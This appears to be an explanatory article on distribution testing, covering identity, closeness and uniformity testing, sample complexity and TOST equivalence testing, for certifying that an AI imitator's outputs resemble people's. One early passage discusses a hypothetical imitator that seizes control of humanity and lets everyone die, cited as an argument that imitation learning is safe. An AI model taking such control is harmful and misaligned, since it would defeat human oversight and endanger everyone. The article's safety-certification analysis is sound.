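# Closeness testing, identity testing and the burden of proof in certifying that a model resembles people

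## What does it mean for a model's outputs to be close to people's?

Distribution testing is the branch of statistics and theoretical computer science that studies how many observations it takes to tell whether two random sources follow the same probabilities or clearly different ones. The sources might be a roulette wheel and the fair wheel its maker promised, or the shoppers of two cities. Statisticians have worked on such problems at least since Karl Pearson introduced the χ² test in 1900. The computer science approach is much newer and grew out of work on checking programs. One difference, according to Canonne (2020) in *A Survey on Distribution Testing*, is that classical results describe what happens as the number of samples grows past the number of possible outcomes, while computer scientists want to know what they can conclude from far fewer samples than outcomes.

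Researchers who study AI systems that imitate people normally have too few samples. In imitation learning, a developer trains a model to produce outputs with the same probabilities as its human demonstrators. Such a model is called an imitator. The familiar example is a language model that has only learned to predict human text. There are too many paragraphs a person might write next to list them all, and nobody will ever collect more than a tiny fraction of them.

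The main reason to certify that an imitator is close to people is safety. A model that is close to people would rarely do things that people would almost never do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to the worst case. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. They argue that an imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation and easy to tell from a person.

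That argument depends on the premise that the imitator imitates well. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove a related result for one cautious design, which hands the decision back to the human demonstrator when its leading hypotheses about that person disagree. Events that would be extremely unlikely with the human in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. But the proof assumes that the imitator's initial hypotheses include the true description of the demonstrator, which they concede is unrealistic in many settings. A developer who cannot assume closeness has to check it by comparing what people do with what the model does, and this requires a numerical measure of closeness.

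### Two lists of probabilities

Take a shop clerk who receives an email from a customer asking for a refund a week after the deadline. Suppose that only four replies are possible. The human distribution is the list of probabilities with which the clerks being imitated, taken together, would send each reply. The imitator has a list of its own over the same four replies. The number of possible outcomes, always written n, is here 4. (The figures are invented.)

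| Reply | Clerks | Imitator | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Offer store credit | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Refund in full | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Pass to a manager | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The differences in the last column add up to 0.30. Half of that, 0.15, is the total variation distance between the two lists. This distance ranges from 0, when the lists are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common.

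Total variation distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two lists give to any event. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "the customer gets something", which here means store credit or a refund. Clerks give that event probability 0.45 and the imitator gives it 0.60, a gap of 0.15. Four outcomes make sixteen events, counting the empty one and the one that contains everything, and the two lists differ by at most 0.15 on each of them. The set of all replies that the clerks give more often than the imitator does always has the largest gap. Here that set is refusing and passing to a manager, at 0.55 against 0.40. Adding store credit to it would shrink the gap, and adding the refund would leave the gap unchanged. Because each list sums to 1, the differences in one direction balance those in the other, so adding up the sizes of all the differences counts the gap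 twice, and halving the total corrects for this.

The sum before halving, 0.30, is the ℓ1 distance, which many papers use to state their results. Total variation is half of ℓ1, so a threshold of 0.2 stated in ℓ1 is a threshold of 0.1 in total variation. All distances below are total variation unless the text names another.

*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models predict human behaviour, already compares 45 models with people's recorded answers by total variation distance. Its score measures how much a model improves on a uniform guess, which spreads its probability evenly over the options. In the refund example the uniform guess lies 0.30 from the clerks, so the imitator, at 0.15, is half as far away. The benchmark treats the recorded answers as the ground truth, although they come from finite groups of respondents. *SimBench* notes that the sampling noise grows when a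 group is narrowed by several characteristics at once. That noise may be tolerable with a handful of answer options and a large group, but it becomes the main problem when the options outnumber the respondents.

There are other ways to measure the gap between two lists. *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2023) justifies using total variation distance partly by what it implies for a distinguisher, meaning any procedure that looks at an output and guesses whether a person or the model produced it. A distinguisher can mistake a clerk for the model or the model for a clerk. For a single output, these two error rates must sum to at least 1 minus the distance, which is 0.85 here. The best rule in the example is to guess "model" whenever the reply offers store credit. It mistakes 30% of clerks' replies for the model's and 55% of the model's replies for a clerk's, so its error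 rates sum to exactly 0.85. If a coin toss decides who writes the reply, this rule is right 57.5% of the time, and no other procedure can do better. Running the replies through another program first doesn't help, because processing can never increase total variation distance.

The main alternative to total variation is Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, taken over outcomes drawn from one of the lists. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the divergence over a model's whole run equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Total variation does not add up this way. But when the average is taken over what people do, Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any of it. The refund imitator never passes an email to a manager, so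 its divergence from the clerks is infinite, even though they pass on only one email in twenty.

Total variation distance also has a weakness that matters for safety. If people do something with probability p, a model within distance ε of them does it with probability at most p + ε, and ε stays the same however small p is. A distance of 0.15 therefore allows a model to put 15% of its probability on an act no person would ever commit. A finite Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the model's outputs instead of people's, would rule that out because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, anything impossible under the reference distribution must then be impossible for the model too. A small total variation distance protects against a rare disaster only if it is small relative to the disaster's tolerable probability.

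### What a tester has to get right

All of this assumed that somebody could read both columns of the table. In practice the clerks' column is hidden, and we have only a pile of emails. One email is weak evidence, as the 57.5% shows. But a hundred independent replies from clerks have about a 99.4% chance of including at least one passed to a manager, and if the imitator's column is known, a single such email proves that the two lists differ.

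A tester is an algorithm that turns such a pile into a verdict. Its input consists of the samples, which it assumes to be independent draws, together with n and a distance ε chosen in advance. Two distributions are ε-far if their total variation distance is at least ε. In the definition that Canonne's survey gives, the tester must do two things:

- if the two distributions are equal, accept with probability at least 2/3;
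- if they are ε-far, reject with probability at least 2/3.

Both promises have to hold for every distribution that fits the description. *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (2015) therefore defines a test's error probability as its highest chance of error on any such distribution. Canonne's book describes the people who work in this field as pessimistic and paranoid. That attitude is reasonable for a safety certificate, since nobody knows beforehand how a model's outputs will differ from people's.

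Between "equal" and "ε-far" lies a gap, and there the definition demands nothing. Set ε to 0.10, and the refund imitator, at 0.15, is ε-far; a valid tester must reject it at least two times in three. Set ε to 0.20 and the same imitator is neither equal to the clerks nor ε-far from them. The tester may then accept it every time, reject it every time or toss a coin, and it remains a perfectly valid tester. (Tolerant testing, which also obliges the tester to accept distributions that are merely near each other, narrows the gap at a price.)

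*Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) calls the equal case "completeness" and the ε-far case "soundness", terms that also apply to certificates. A certificate is sound if a far model rarely receives it, and complete if a close model usually does. An ordinary tester guarantees less than this kind of completeness, because it only has to accept a model that matches people exactly.

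The conventional error rate of one in three is far too high for a certificate, but running the tester several times on fresh samples and taking the majority verdict can make the error probability, written δ, as small as one likes. The proof in Canonne's book uses 18 ln(1/δ) repetitions, rounded up, which is 83 for an error probability of one in a hundred and 249 for one in a million. Making errors ten thousand times rarer therefore only triples the number of samples needed. The distance ε and the number of outcomes n affect that number much more.

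The sample complexity of a task is the number of samples that is both sufficient and necessary for it, meaning that some tester succeeds with that many and no tester, however much computing power it has, succeeds with substantially fewer. The second condition makes the theory useful here because it can show that a given number of samples is too few for any method to certify a model, including methods nobody has invented yet.

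Theorists state sample complexity up to constant factors. A task said to take on the order of n/ε² samples might take half that many or ten times as many. Theorists omit the constants partly because they depend on conventions. Canonne's survey uses a success probability of 2/3, while *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) uses 4/5 and states that the exact figure is immaterial. Expressing the same threshold in ℓ1 distance instead of total variation changes 1/ε² by a factor of four without changing the task.

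The other reason is that n can affect the sample count far more than the constants do. Learning an entire unknown distribution to within ε takes on the order of n/ε² samples. With ε at 0.1 and constants dropped, that is 400 for the four replies and 100 million for a list of a million outcomes. A reader budgeting a study would need the constant, but one who only wants to know whether the study is conceivable usually would not. The sample counts that follow also leave out constants.

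### One unknown list or two

The number of samples a tester needs depends on how much is known about the distributions at the start. In identity testing, one distribution is fully known, and the tester uses samples from an unknown distribution to decide whether it equals the known one or is ε-far from it. In closeness testing, both distributions are unknown, and the tester makes the same decision using samples from each. Closeness testing needs at least as many samples as identity testing, because a closeness tester can also do identity testing if it is given samples drawn from the known distribution.

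A casino that checks a roulette wheel is doing identity testing, because it knows a fair wheel's probabilities and compares the observed spins with them. *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* describes the typical use of closeness testing as finding out whether the same entity produced two sets of data. A historian who wants to know whether one person wrote two bundles of unsigned letters faces this kind of problem, because she has no list of probabilities for either writer.

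Whether comparing an imitator with people is identity testing or closeness testing depends on the tester's access to the model, since the human distribution is always unknown. A developer who holds the model can often read its probabilities directly. *SimBench* does this for base models (those trained only to predict text) by taking the probability the model assigns to each answer option. The task is then identity testing, in which, somewhat surprisingly, the model supplies the known distribution and people supply the samples to test against it. An outside auditor who can only send prompts and collect replies faces closeness testing, because both distributions are unknown.

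The literature uses "equivalence testing" for two different things. Some computer science papers, including *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, use it as another name for closeness testing. In statistics, an equivalence test starts from the null hypothesis that the difference exceeds a margin declared in advance. That hypothesis stands unless the data overturn it, and rejecting it supports similarity. A closeness tester does not presume a difference, and it can accept two distributions that are not equal. From here on, "closeness testing" means the computer science task, and "equivalence test" means only the statistical procedure.

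## Why does it cost more to compare two unknown distributions than to check one against a known one?

The simplest reference distribution is the uniform one, which gives each of the n outcomes probability 1/n. Suppose a shop prints a voucher code on every receipt and claims that its machine picks the code evenly from a list of one million. An inspector with 100,000 receipts can't estimate each code's probability, because about nine codes in ten never appear and most of the others appear only once. But she can test the shop's claim just by counting the pairs of receipts that share a code.

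### Counting repeats

A repeat is a pair of samples with the same outcome, so a code that appears on three receipts makes three repeats, one for each pair of receipts. A batch of m samples contains m(m−1)/2 pairs. The chance that both samples in a pair show a particular code is the square of that code's probability, so the chance that the pair matches is the sum of these squares over all codes. For the uniform distribution over n codes, this sum is 1/n.

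Any departure from uniform raises the chance that two samples match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. Each of the n probabilities equals 1/n plus a deviation. The deviations add up to 0 because the probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of squares is 1/n plus the sum of the squared deviations. If the distribution is ε-far from uniform in total variation, which is half the ℓ1 distance, the sizes of the deviations add up to at least 2ε. The sum of their squares is smallest when every deviation has the same size, 2ε/n, which gives 4ε²/n. An ε-far distribution therefore produces, on average, at least 1 + 4ε² times as many matching pairs as the uniform one. When ε is 0.1, that is at least 4% more.

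The inspector's 100,000 receipts form about 5 billion pairs. If the shop's claim is true, she should find about 5,000 repeats, though chance typically moves the count by about 71 (the square root of 5,000) either way. If the machine is 0.1-far from uniform, she should find at least 5,200 on average. A cut-off at 5,100 separates the two cases well. With only 10,000 receipts, the averages would be 50 and 52, and chance would move the count by about 7, so the test would be useless.

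The same comparison gives the number of samples needed in general. With m samples and n codes, the surplus of repeats is about 2m²ε²/n, while chance moves the count by about m/√(2n). The surplus grows with m² and the chance variation only with m, so the surplus exceeds the chance variation once m is on the order of √n/ε². For a million codes and ε = 0.1, this is 100,000 samples, a tenth of the number of codes.

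I have skipped one difficulty, which took theorists sixteen years to settle.

The figure for chance variation assumes a fair machine. A lopsided one can give a much more variable count, so a proof has to show that its extra repeats always outweigh the added variation. Goldreich and Ron introduced the test in 2000, and their analysis required √n/ε⁴ samples, or 10 million for the voucher codes. Paninski reduced this to √n/ε² in 2008 with a closely related test that counts the outcomes seen exactly once, although Canonne notes that his proof did not cover very small ε. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) showed that the original test was already optimal and that the earlier analysis had overestimated the samples it needed.

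No test can do substantially better. Canonne gives a simple argument for the √n part. In his example, a machine uses only half of the codes, picked at random beforehand, and gives each of them probability 2/n, which puts it at distance 1/2 from uniform. In a batch much smaller than √n (1,000 here), all the codes will almost certainly be different, whether the machine is fair or not. The inspector doesn't know which half the machine uses, so a list without repeats fits both cases equally well.

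For the ε² part, Paninski arranged the codes in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which code in each pair gets probability (1+2ε)/n and which gets (1−2ε)/n. Every machine built this way is exactly ε-far from uniform. He then compared a batch of m samples from one of these machines, chosen at random, with a batch of m samples from the uniform distribution. The distance between the distributions of the two batches depends on m²ε⁴/n, and it shrinks towards zero when m is much smaller than √n/ε². With so few samples, every test fails on some of these machines.

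### Any known reference

Most reference distributions are far from uniform. If the shop openly favours some codes, those codes will repeat often even when the machine works as described, so the raw count of repeats is of little use on its own. A tester who has the full list of reference probabilities can correct for the expected repeats.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2016), in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, do so by splitting common outcomes into pieces. An outcome with reference probability q gets one piece, plus as many more as n times q rounded down. Each time that outcome turns up in a sample, the tester picks one of its pieces at random and records the piece instead. Here is the procedure applied to the refund example, with the imitator's list as the known reference and n = 4:

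| Reply | Imitator | Pieces | Imitator, per piece | Clerks, per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.40 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Offer store credit | 0.45 | 2 | 0.225 | 0.150 |
| Refund in full | 0.15 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Pass to a manager | 0.00 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.050 |

The distance between the two lists is still 0.15, because the tester divides both probabilities of an outcome by the same number. No piece now has a reference probability above 1/4. In general, there are at most 2n pieces, each with a reference probability of at most 1/n. With the reference this flat, a test based on repeats works again and needs on the order of √n/ε² samples, as in the uniform case.

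Goldreich (2019), in *The uniform distribution is complete with respect to testing identity*, extended the idea by reducing identity testing for any fixed reference to uniformity testing itself. According to *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, his reduction replaces n outcomes at distance ε with 6n outcomes at distance ε/3. Substituting these values into √n/ε² multiplies the number of samples by about 22, a constant factor of the kind the formula omits.

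Identity testing needs at least on the order of √n/ε² samples in the worst case, because the reference may be the uniform distribution, and testing uniformity already requires that many. A matching upper bound took longer to find. In 2001 Batu and colleagues grouped outcomes with similar reference probabilities and tested each group for uniformity, which by Canonne's account took about √n log n/ε⁶ samples. Valiant and Valiant established the exact order in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, and their result goes well beyond the worst case.

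### Two piles and no list

Splitting relies on knowing which outcomes are common. In closeness testing, the tester doesn't know this and has only samples from the two distributions.

Let X be the number of times an outcome appears in the first pile and Y the number of times it appears in the second, with about m samples in each. An obvious measure of disagreement is (X−Y)², added up over all outcomes. Unfortunately this sum is large even when the two distributions are equal, because counts vary by chance. An outcome that appears five times per pile on average might turn up seven times in one and four times in the other, which adds 9 to the total for no reason at all. The cure is to subtract the amount that chance contributes. When an outcome has the same probability in both distributions, the average of (X−Y)² equals the average of X+Y. (This is exact if the size of each pile is itself random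 in a particular way, a standard convenience that barely changes the cost.) So the tester adds up

(X − Y)² − X − Y

over all outcomes. The average of this sum is zero if the distributions are equal. Otherwise it is m² times the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities.

Multiplying out the square shows that the sum again counts repeats. It equals twice the number of repeats within the two piles, minus twice the number of matches between them. An outcome that appears once in one pile and never in the other contributes 1 − 1 = 0. One that appears twice in one pile and never in the other contributes +2, and one that appears once in each contributes −2. If both piles come from the same source, the repeats and matches cancel on average.

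However, common outcomes dominate the plain sum's chance variation. An outcome that averages 100 appearances per pile typically moves the sum by about 280, while one that averages a single appearance moves it by about 3. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, use the plain sum to estimate ℓ2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. For ℓ1 distance, and so for total variation, they divide each term by X+Y before adding. When the distributions are equal, no outcome then typically moves the sum by more than about 1.4.

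Their proof compares signal with noise, much as the inspector did. Suppose first that m is smaller than n. If the distributions are ε-far, the divided sum averages at least on the order of m²ε²/n, while chance moves it by about √m, since at most about m outcomes appear at all. The signal wins when m reaches n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). If m is larger than n, the signal is on the order of mε² and the noise about √n, so m has to reach √n/ε². The sample complexity of closeness testing is the larger of the two:

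max(n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √n/ε²).

Batu and colleagues started this line of work in 2000 with a test that needed n^(2/3) log n/ε^(8/3) samples. It estimated the probabilities of common outcomes directly and compared the rare ones by counting repeats. Paul Valiant later proved that n^(2/3) was unavoidable, and Chan and colleagues then settled the dependence on ε.

### How common outcomes hide a difference among rare ones

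The exponent 2/3 comes from a pair of distributions that Chan and colleagues constructed to be as hard to tell apart as possible. With a million stock replies to choose from and ε set to 0.1, the clerks and the imitator share about 194,000 common replies, each with a probability of about 4.6 in a million. These make up 90% of what each sends. The clerks' other 10% is spread over 250,000 rare replies, each with a probability of 0.4 in a million, and the imitator's is spread in the same way over 250,000 different ones. The distance between the two distributions is exactly 0.1.

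A tester who could read the imitator's list would find it very easy to tell this pair apart. One in ten of the clerks' replies has probability zero under the imitator, so a dozen replies would probably include one of these.

Now suppose the tester no longer has the list and collects 100,000 replies from each side. About 9,600 of the clerks' rare replies turn up once in their pile and never in the imitator's. But so do about 36,000 of the common replies, because even a common reply appears only 0.46 times on average in a pile of this size. Without the list, the tester can't tell which replies are rare. Even counting the rare ones wouldn't help much, because about 9,200 of them would still have appeared once in the clerks' pile and never in the imitator's if the imitator had used the same rare replies as the clerks.

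The useful evidence is in the matches between the piles. If the two sides used the same rare replies, those replies would produce about 400 matches, and here they produce none. But the common replies produce about 42,000 matches, a number the tester must estimate from the repeats within each pile. This comparison varies by chance by about 290 in either direction, so a shortfall of 400 is weak evidence. With 215,000 replies from each side, the shortfall grows to nearly 1,900 and the chance variation only to about 620.

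The recipe sets the frequency of the common replies so that each appears about once in a pile of the critical size. Making them more common would not make the problem harder, because they would then appear several times in each pile, and the tester could recognise them and set them aside. If they were rarer, they would produce fewer matches to hide the shortfall.

The table compares the costs of the different tasks, with constants dropped. Closeness testing needs its number from each of the two sources.

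| Outcomes (n) | Distance (ε) | Identity testing | Closeness testing | Learning the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 100,000 | 215,000 | 100 million |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 100 million | 2.15 billion | 100 trillion |

For a million outcomes at ε = 0.1, comparing two unknown distributions takes roughly twice as many samples as checking one against a known reference. That increase is small next to the thousandfold reduction in samples from testing rather than learning. The ratio between the two tests grows slowly with the number of outcomes n, as n^(1/6), and reaches about 22 for a trillion outcomes.

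The penalty disappears in the second row. The two terms in the closeness bound are equal when ε = n^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 for a million outcomes, and both tests then need about n samples. For any smaller ε, they need more samples than there are outcomes. We can then tell well enough from the samples which outcomes are common, so a list of reference probabilities reduces the number of samples needed by no more than a constant factor.

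### Letting the model be the reference

So far both samples have been the same size. They don't need to be when one comes from a model, because another thousand replies from the model cost almost nothing, while clerks have to write each additional human reply.

Bhattacharya and Valiant (2018), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, worked out how far a large pile from one source can make up for a small one from the other. Given m₁ samples from the first source, with m₁ at least n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), the second source has to supply on the order of

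max(n/(√m₁ · ε²), √n/ε²).

In the running example, the test needs 215,000 human replies when it has 215,000 model replies. With 500,000 model replies it needs about 141,000 human ones, and with a million it needs 100,000. Adding more model replies doesn't reduce that number further. Even with complete knowledge of the model, which Bhattacharya and Valiant describe as the limiting case of an arbitrarily large sample, the test still needs the 100,000 human replies that identity testing requires.

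Their proof requires ε to be greater than n^(−1/12), which is about 0.32 for a million outcomes, so it does not cover the example. Diakonikolas and Kane prove the same trade-off for every ε, with a method that also makes it easier to understand. A tester without a reference list can't calculate how many pieces a common outcome should get, but it can set aside a preliminary batch of model replies and give an outcome one extra piece each time it appears there. A larger batch flattens the distribution more, which reduces the number of samples needed in the actual test. When samples from both sources are equally hard to get, the best compromise between batch size and test size gives the ordinary closeness bound. When samples from one source are almost unlimited, the tester can use a preliminary batch of about n samples, and the scarce source only has to supply √n/ε². This takes far fewer samples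 than learning the model's distribution to within ε.

If the developer can compute the model's probabilities, even the preliminary batch is unnecessary. The task becomes identity testing with the model as the known reference, which answers the same question because total variation distance is the same in both directions. The number of human replies needed falls from 215,000 to 100,000, or from 2.15 billion to 100 million if there are a trillion outcomes. The developer doesn't need to write out all n probabilities, because the splitting method uses the model's probability only for outcomes that appear in a sample. The method also needs about as many model replies as human ones.

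This role swap works only if the probabilities are those of the system people will actually use. Developers often change a model's raw probabilities before release, for instance with a filter or with a temperature setting that makes its choices more or less random. A test against the raw probabilities would then certify a different distribution from the one in use. The tester also has to trust the reported probabilities. An auditor who can't check them can sample the model instead, but this takes about n replies, which is practical only when n is modest, and for long texts n is far too large.

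Using the model's known probabilities instead of samples from it does not relax the requirements on the human data. The human replies must still be independent draws from one distribution, all made in the situation to which the model's probabilities apply. A model that imitates people very well but imperfectly still has no guarantee of passing.

### The price of a smaller error

All these figures are for a test that may be wrong one time in three. Repeating the test and taking the majority verdict could cut the error probability δ to one in a million, but it would require about 14 times as many samples (ln(1/δ)), so 100,000 human replies would become 1.4 million.

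*Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* shows that repeating an identity test to reduce its error probability δ uses more samples than necessary. Identity testing needs on the order of (√(n ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ))/ε² samples, so when n is large that number grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ). An error probability of one in a million then takes about 372,000 replies.

Reaching this bound requires a different test, because repeat counting is unreliable when the allowed error rate is very small. If many samples happen to land on the same outcome, the number of repeats jumps, and this happens too often for a test that may fail only once in a million runs. For the uniform case, the paper's test computes the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the uniform distribution. With the inspector's 100,000 receipts, this distance is about 0.905 even for a perfectly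 fair machine, since 90.5% of the codes are missing from her pile. For one of Paninski's lopsided machines at ε = 0.1, it is about 0.0002 greater on average, and chance moves it by only about 0.00007. The observed distance is therefore a poor estimate of the true distance, but it varies so little between runs that the test can detect this small difference.

A similar reduction in sample size is possible for closeness testing. In *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2020) take two sets of samples from each source and check whether sets from different sources differ more than sets from the same source. The leading term of their bound grows with the cube root of ln(1/δ), so in the example it rises from 215,000 samples to about 517,000 for an error probability of one in a million. For either task, a strict certificate therefore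 needs several times as many samples as a lax one, but this increase doesn't change what kind of study is conceivable.

### References that are easier than the worst case

The bound √n/ε² has to hold for every reference, and the uniform distribution requires the most samples. Testing against a model that spreads its probability unevenly takes fewer. In the extreme case, if the model always gives the same reply, a few dozen human replies are enough to tell whether people nearly always give it too, however many other replies are possible.

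Valiant and Valiant worked out how many samples are needed to test against each particular reference distribution. In Canonne's version, the calculation leaves out the most probable outcome, as well as the least probable ones up to a total probability of ε/16. It then raises each remaining probability to the power 2/3, adds the results, raises the sum to the power 3/2 and divides by ε². This gives the order of the number of samples, with a minimum of 1/ε. No test can use substantially fewer, even one designed for that reference. For the uniform distribution, the formula again gives √n/ε², up to a constant factor.

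Suppose a model has a million possible replies and gives 90% of its probability evenly to 1,000 common ones, spreading the other 10% over the rest. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives about 16,000 human replies instead of 100,000. If the common replies account for 99.5%, the rest falls below the ε/16 threshold and is ignored, and the formula gives about 3,200. Both cases have the same number of possible replies, so the difference comes entirely from how much probability lies in the long tail of rare ones. Bhattacharya and Valiant note that in language data, as in genetics and customer records, many things appear only once in a dataset. Such data have long tails, so a developer shouldn't count on the lower figure without calculating it.

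With the roles swapped, the model is the reference, and the number of human samples needed depends only on its distribution. A developer who can compute the model's probabilities can therefore work out the order of that number before collecting any human responses.

An auditor who can only sample has no such forecast, but can still benefit from an uneven distribution. Diakonikolas and Kane give a closeness test that sets its sample size as it runs and, apart from logarithmic factors, never needs more samples than the worst-case bound. When every outcome has a probability of either about 1/n or some larger value x, their test needs fewer samples than that bound unless x is near ε^(4/3)/n^(2/3). With a million outcomes and ε at 0.1, that value is 4.6 in a million, which is the probability of the common replies in the hard pair.

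## Why does a test that finds no difference not certify closeness?

Suppose a developer collects 20 replies from the clerks and 20 from the refund imitator, compares how often each side offers store credit, and finds no significant difference. The true rates are 30% and 45%. With so few replies, a standard test at the 5% level would pass this imitator about 83% of the time and an exact copy of the clerks 95% of the time, so a pass is very weak evidence that the developer has built the copy rather than the imitator.

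A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two sources are the same, and rejects it only if the data would be surprising under it. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever claims there is a difference. This guards against false discoveries when a scientist claims to have found an effect, but it is a poor basis for a safety certificate. The developer wants the test to find no difference, and the easiest way to get that result is to collect too little data to detect one.

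Collecting a lot of data causes the opposite problem, because the test then rejects even a very close imitator. Suppose a much better model matches the clerks except that it offers store credit 31% of the time and refuses 49% of the time. Its total variation distance from them is only 0.01. With 200 replies from each side, it passes about 94% of the time, but with 100,000 from each side, it fails more than 99% of the time. A mediocre model in a tiny study is therefore far more likely to pass than this excellent model is in a thorough one.

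### How drug regulation reversed the burden

Makers of generic drugs faced this problem decades ago. They have to show that their version of a drug delivers about as much of the active substance into the blood as the original. For years, the standard method was to count the two products as equivalent if a test at the 5% level found no difference and the test's power, meaning its estimated chance of detecting a difference as large as the permitted limit, was at least 80%. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, called this method the power approach and examined it in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987).

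The second condition would have stopped the developer who had 20 emails, but the rule still gives absurd results, as one of Schuirmann's examples shows. In his example, the average amounts delivered by the two drugs are allowed to differ by up to 20 units, and the observed difference is 10 in each of two studies. The studies differ only in their standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the observed difference.

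| Observed difference | Standard error | Power approach | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Equivalent | Equivalence not shown |
| 10 | 2 | Equivalence not shown | Equivalent |

The second study is more precise, and it leaves little doubt that the true difference is below 20. The power approach rejects it because it is precise enough to distinguish a difference of 10 from 0.

The last column gives the results of the method Schuirmann preferred, two one-sided tests (TOST). This is an equivalence test, so the company has to reject the hypothesis that the products differ by at least the margin. That hypothesis has two halves, because the copy might deliver too little or too much. The company runs an ordinary one-sided test against each half and can claim equivalence only if both tests reject. If either test fails to reject, the study has not shown that the products are equivalent,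 but it has not shown that they differ either, and another study of the same products might show equivalence.

Under TOST, the products pass exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside the limits. The figure is 90% because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate, and the interval leaves out 5% at each end. The two tests don't need the stricter level usually required when running several tests, because the true difference cannot lie beyond both limits. A false pass therefore requires an error in the test for the one limit that the true difference lies beyond. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves that the error rate of the whole procedure is exactly that of each single test.

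The power approach has no such fixed error rate. Schuirmann calculated that it passes unequal products up to 6.0% of the time in a study with about 12 volunteers and up to 9.6% of the time in one with about 42, and the maximum approaches 20% as the number of volunteers grows. Many users of the approach believed the maximum was 5%.

Regulators adopted the reversed test. For most drugs, the limits now apply to the ratio between the two averages, and the 90% interval has to lie between 80% and 125%. Because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8, it doesn't matter which product's average is the numerator. A copy with an observed ratio of 95% passes if its interval runs from 88% to 103%, but if the interval runs from 78% to 116%, it fails and its maker has to run a larger study.

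### How large the reversed test has to be

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the observed difference. With a margin m, TOST therefore passes when the size of the observed difference is at most

m − 1.645 × standard error.

If the standard error is too large, the cutoff for the size of the estimated difference is negative and no result can pass. *Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020) derives the exact power of TOST and shows that it is zero in this case. A study that is far too small therefore always fails TOST, whereas an ordinary significance test would nearly always find no significant difference and pass it.

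Suppose that the true difference is zero and the company wants an 80% chance of passing. The observed difference may then fall outside the permitted range 20% of the time, which is 10% on each side. A normal distribution has 10% of its probability above 1.282 standard errors, so the margin must equal 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors. The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single measured difference and n, in this calculation only, is the number of measurements. Solving for n gives

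n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × s²/m², or about 8.56 s²/m².

*Automatic Passenger Counting* (2018), which applies equivalence testing to devices that count passengers, and *A noniterative sample size procedure for tests based on t distributions* (2018) use the same formula. Halving the margin quadruples the number of measurements needed.

Language model compression provides a recent example of the formula. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, then say that the loss in quality is negligible. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compression methods on the same model and the same 1,000 maths problems. Averaged over five runs that varied the data used for compression, the two versions scored 74.28% and 73.70%, a difference of only 0.58 percentage points. Yet they disagreed on 17.66% of the problems. Only the first version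 was right on 9.12%, and only the second on 8.54%, so the disagreements almost cancelled in the overall scores.

The number of problems an equivalence test needs depends on how often the two versions disagree. On each problem the difference in correctness is −1, 0 or 1, and its square is 1 when only one version is correct and 0 otherwise. If the versions' true accuracies are equal, the variance of this difference, s², equals the disagreement rate, 0.1766. For a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates that the test needs 2,730 problems, nearly three times the 1,000 that were run.

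The shortfall is larger still. Singh's formula uses 0.842 where the standard formula uses 1.282, so it accounts for failures in only one direction. When the true difference is zero, the observed difference can be too far from zero in either direction, and 2,730 problems give a 60% chance of passing instead of the intended 80%. The standard formula requires about 3,781 problems.

With 1,000 problems, a single comparison of the two versions has a standard error of 1.33 points, so its 90% interval extends about 2.2 points each way. That interval is too wide to fit inside a margin of 2 points, even if the two scores are identical. Passing the test requires at least about 1,200 problems.

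These numbers hold only if the true difference is zero. If the two versions really differ by 1 point, well within the margin, 3,781 problems give only about a 42% chance of passing, and an 80% chance requires about 10,900. Tolerating a real difference in one rate roughly triples the number of problems needed here, and tolerating one in a whole distribution increases the sample size by far more.

### Claims without a margin

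Using rules fixed in advance, Singh also audited developers' published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, or nearly so. The claims came from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. Of 17 candidates, 16 met the criteria. None of the 16 had a numerical margin declared beforehand. Ten used words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a number measured afterwards. None came with problem-by-problem results for the tasks it covered, so no outsider can rerun the comparison.

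Sample size was much less of an issue. Eleven claims reported enough detail for Singh to assess, and ten of them rested on enough problems for a margin of 2 points. The exception used 1,838 problems against an estimated requirement of 2,010. The standard formula raises every requirement by 39%, but the ten should still pass, since Singh estimates that their tests could all detect differences of half the margin or less. These developers had enough data to support a definite claim, but they never said what size of loss would have refuted it.

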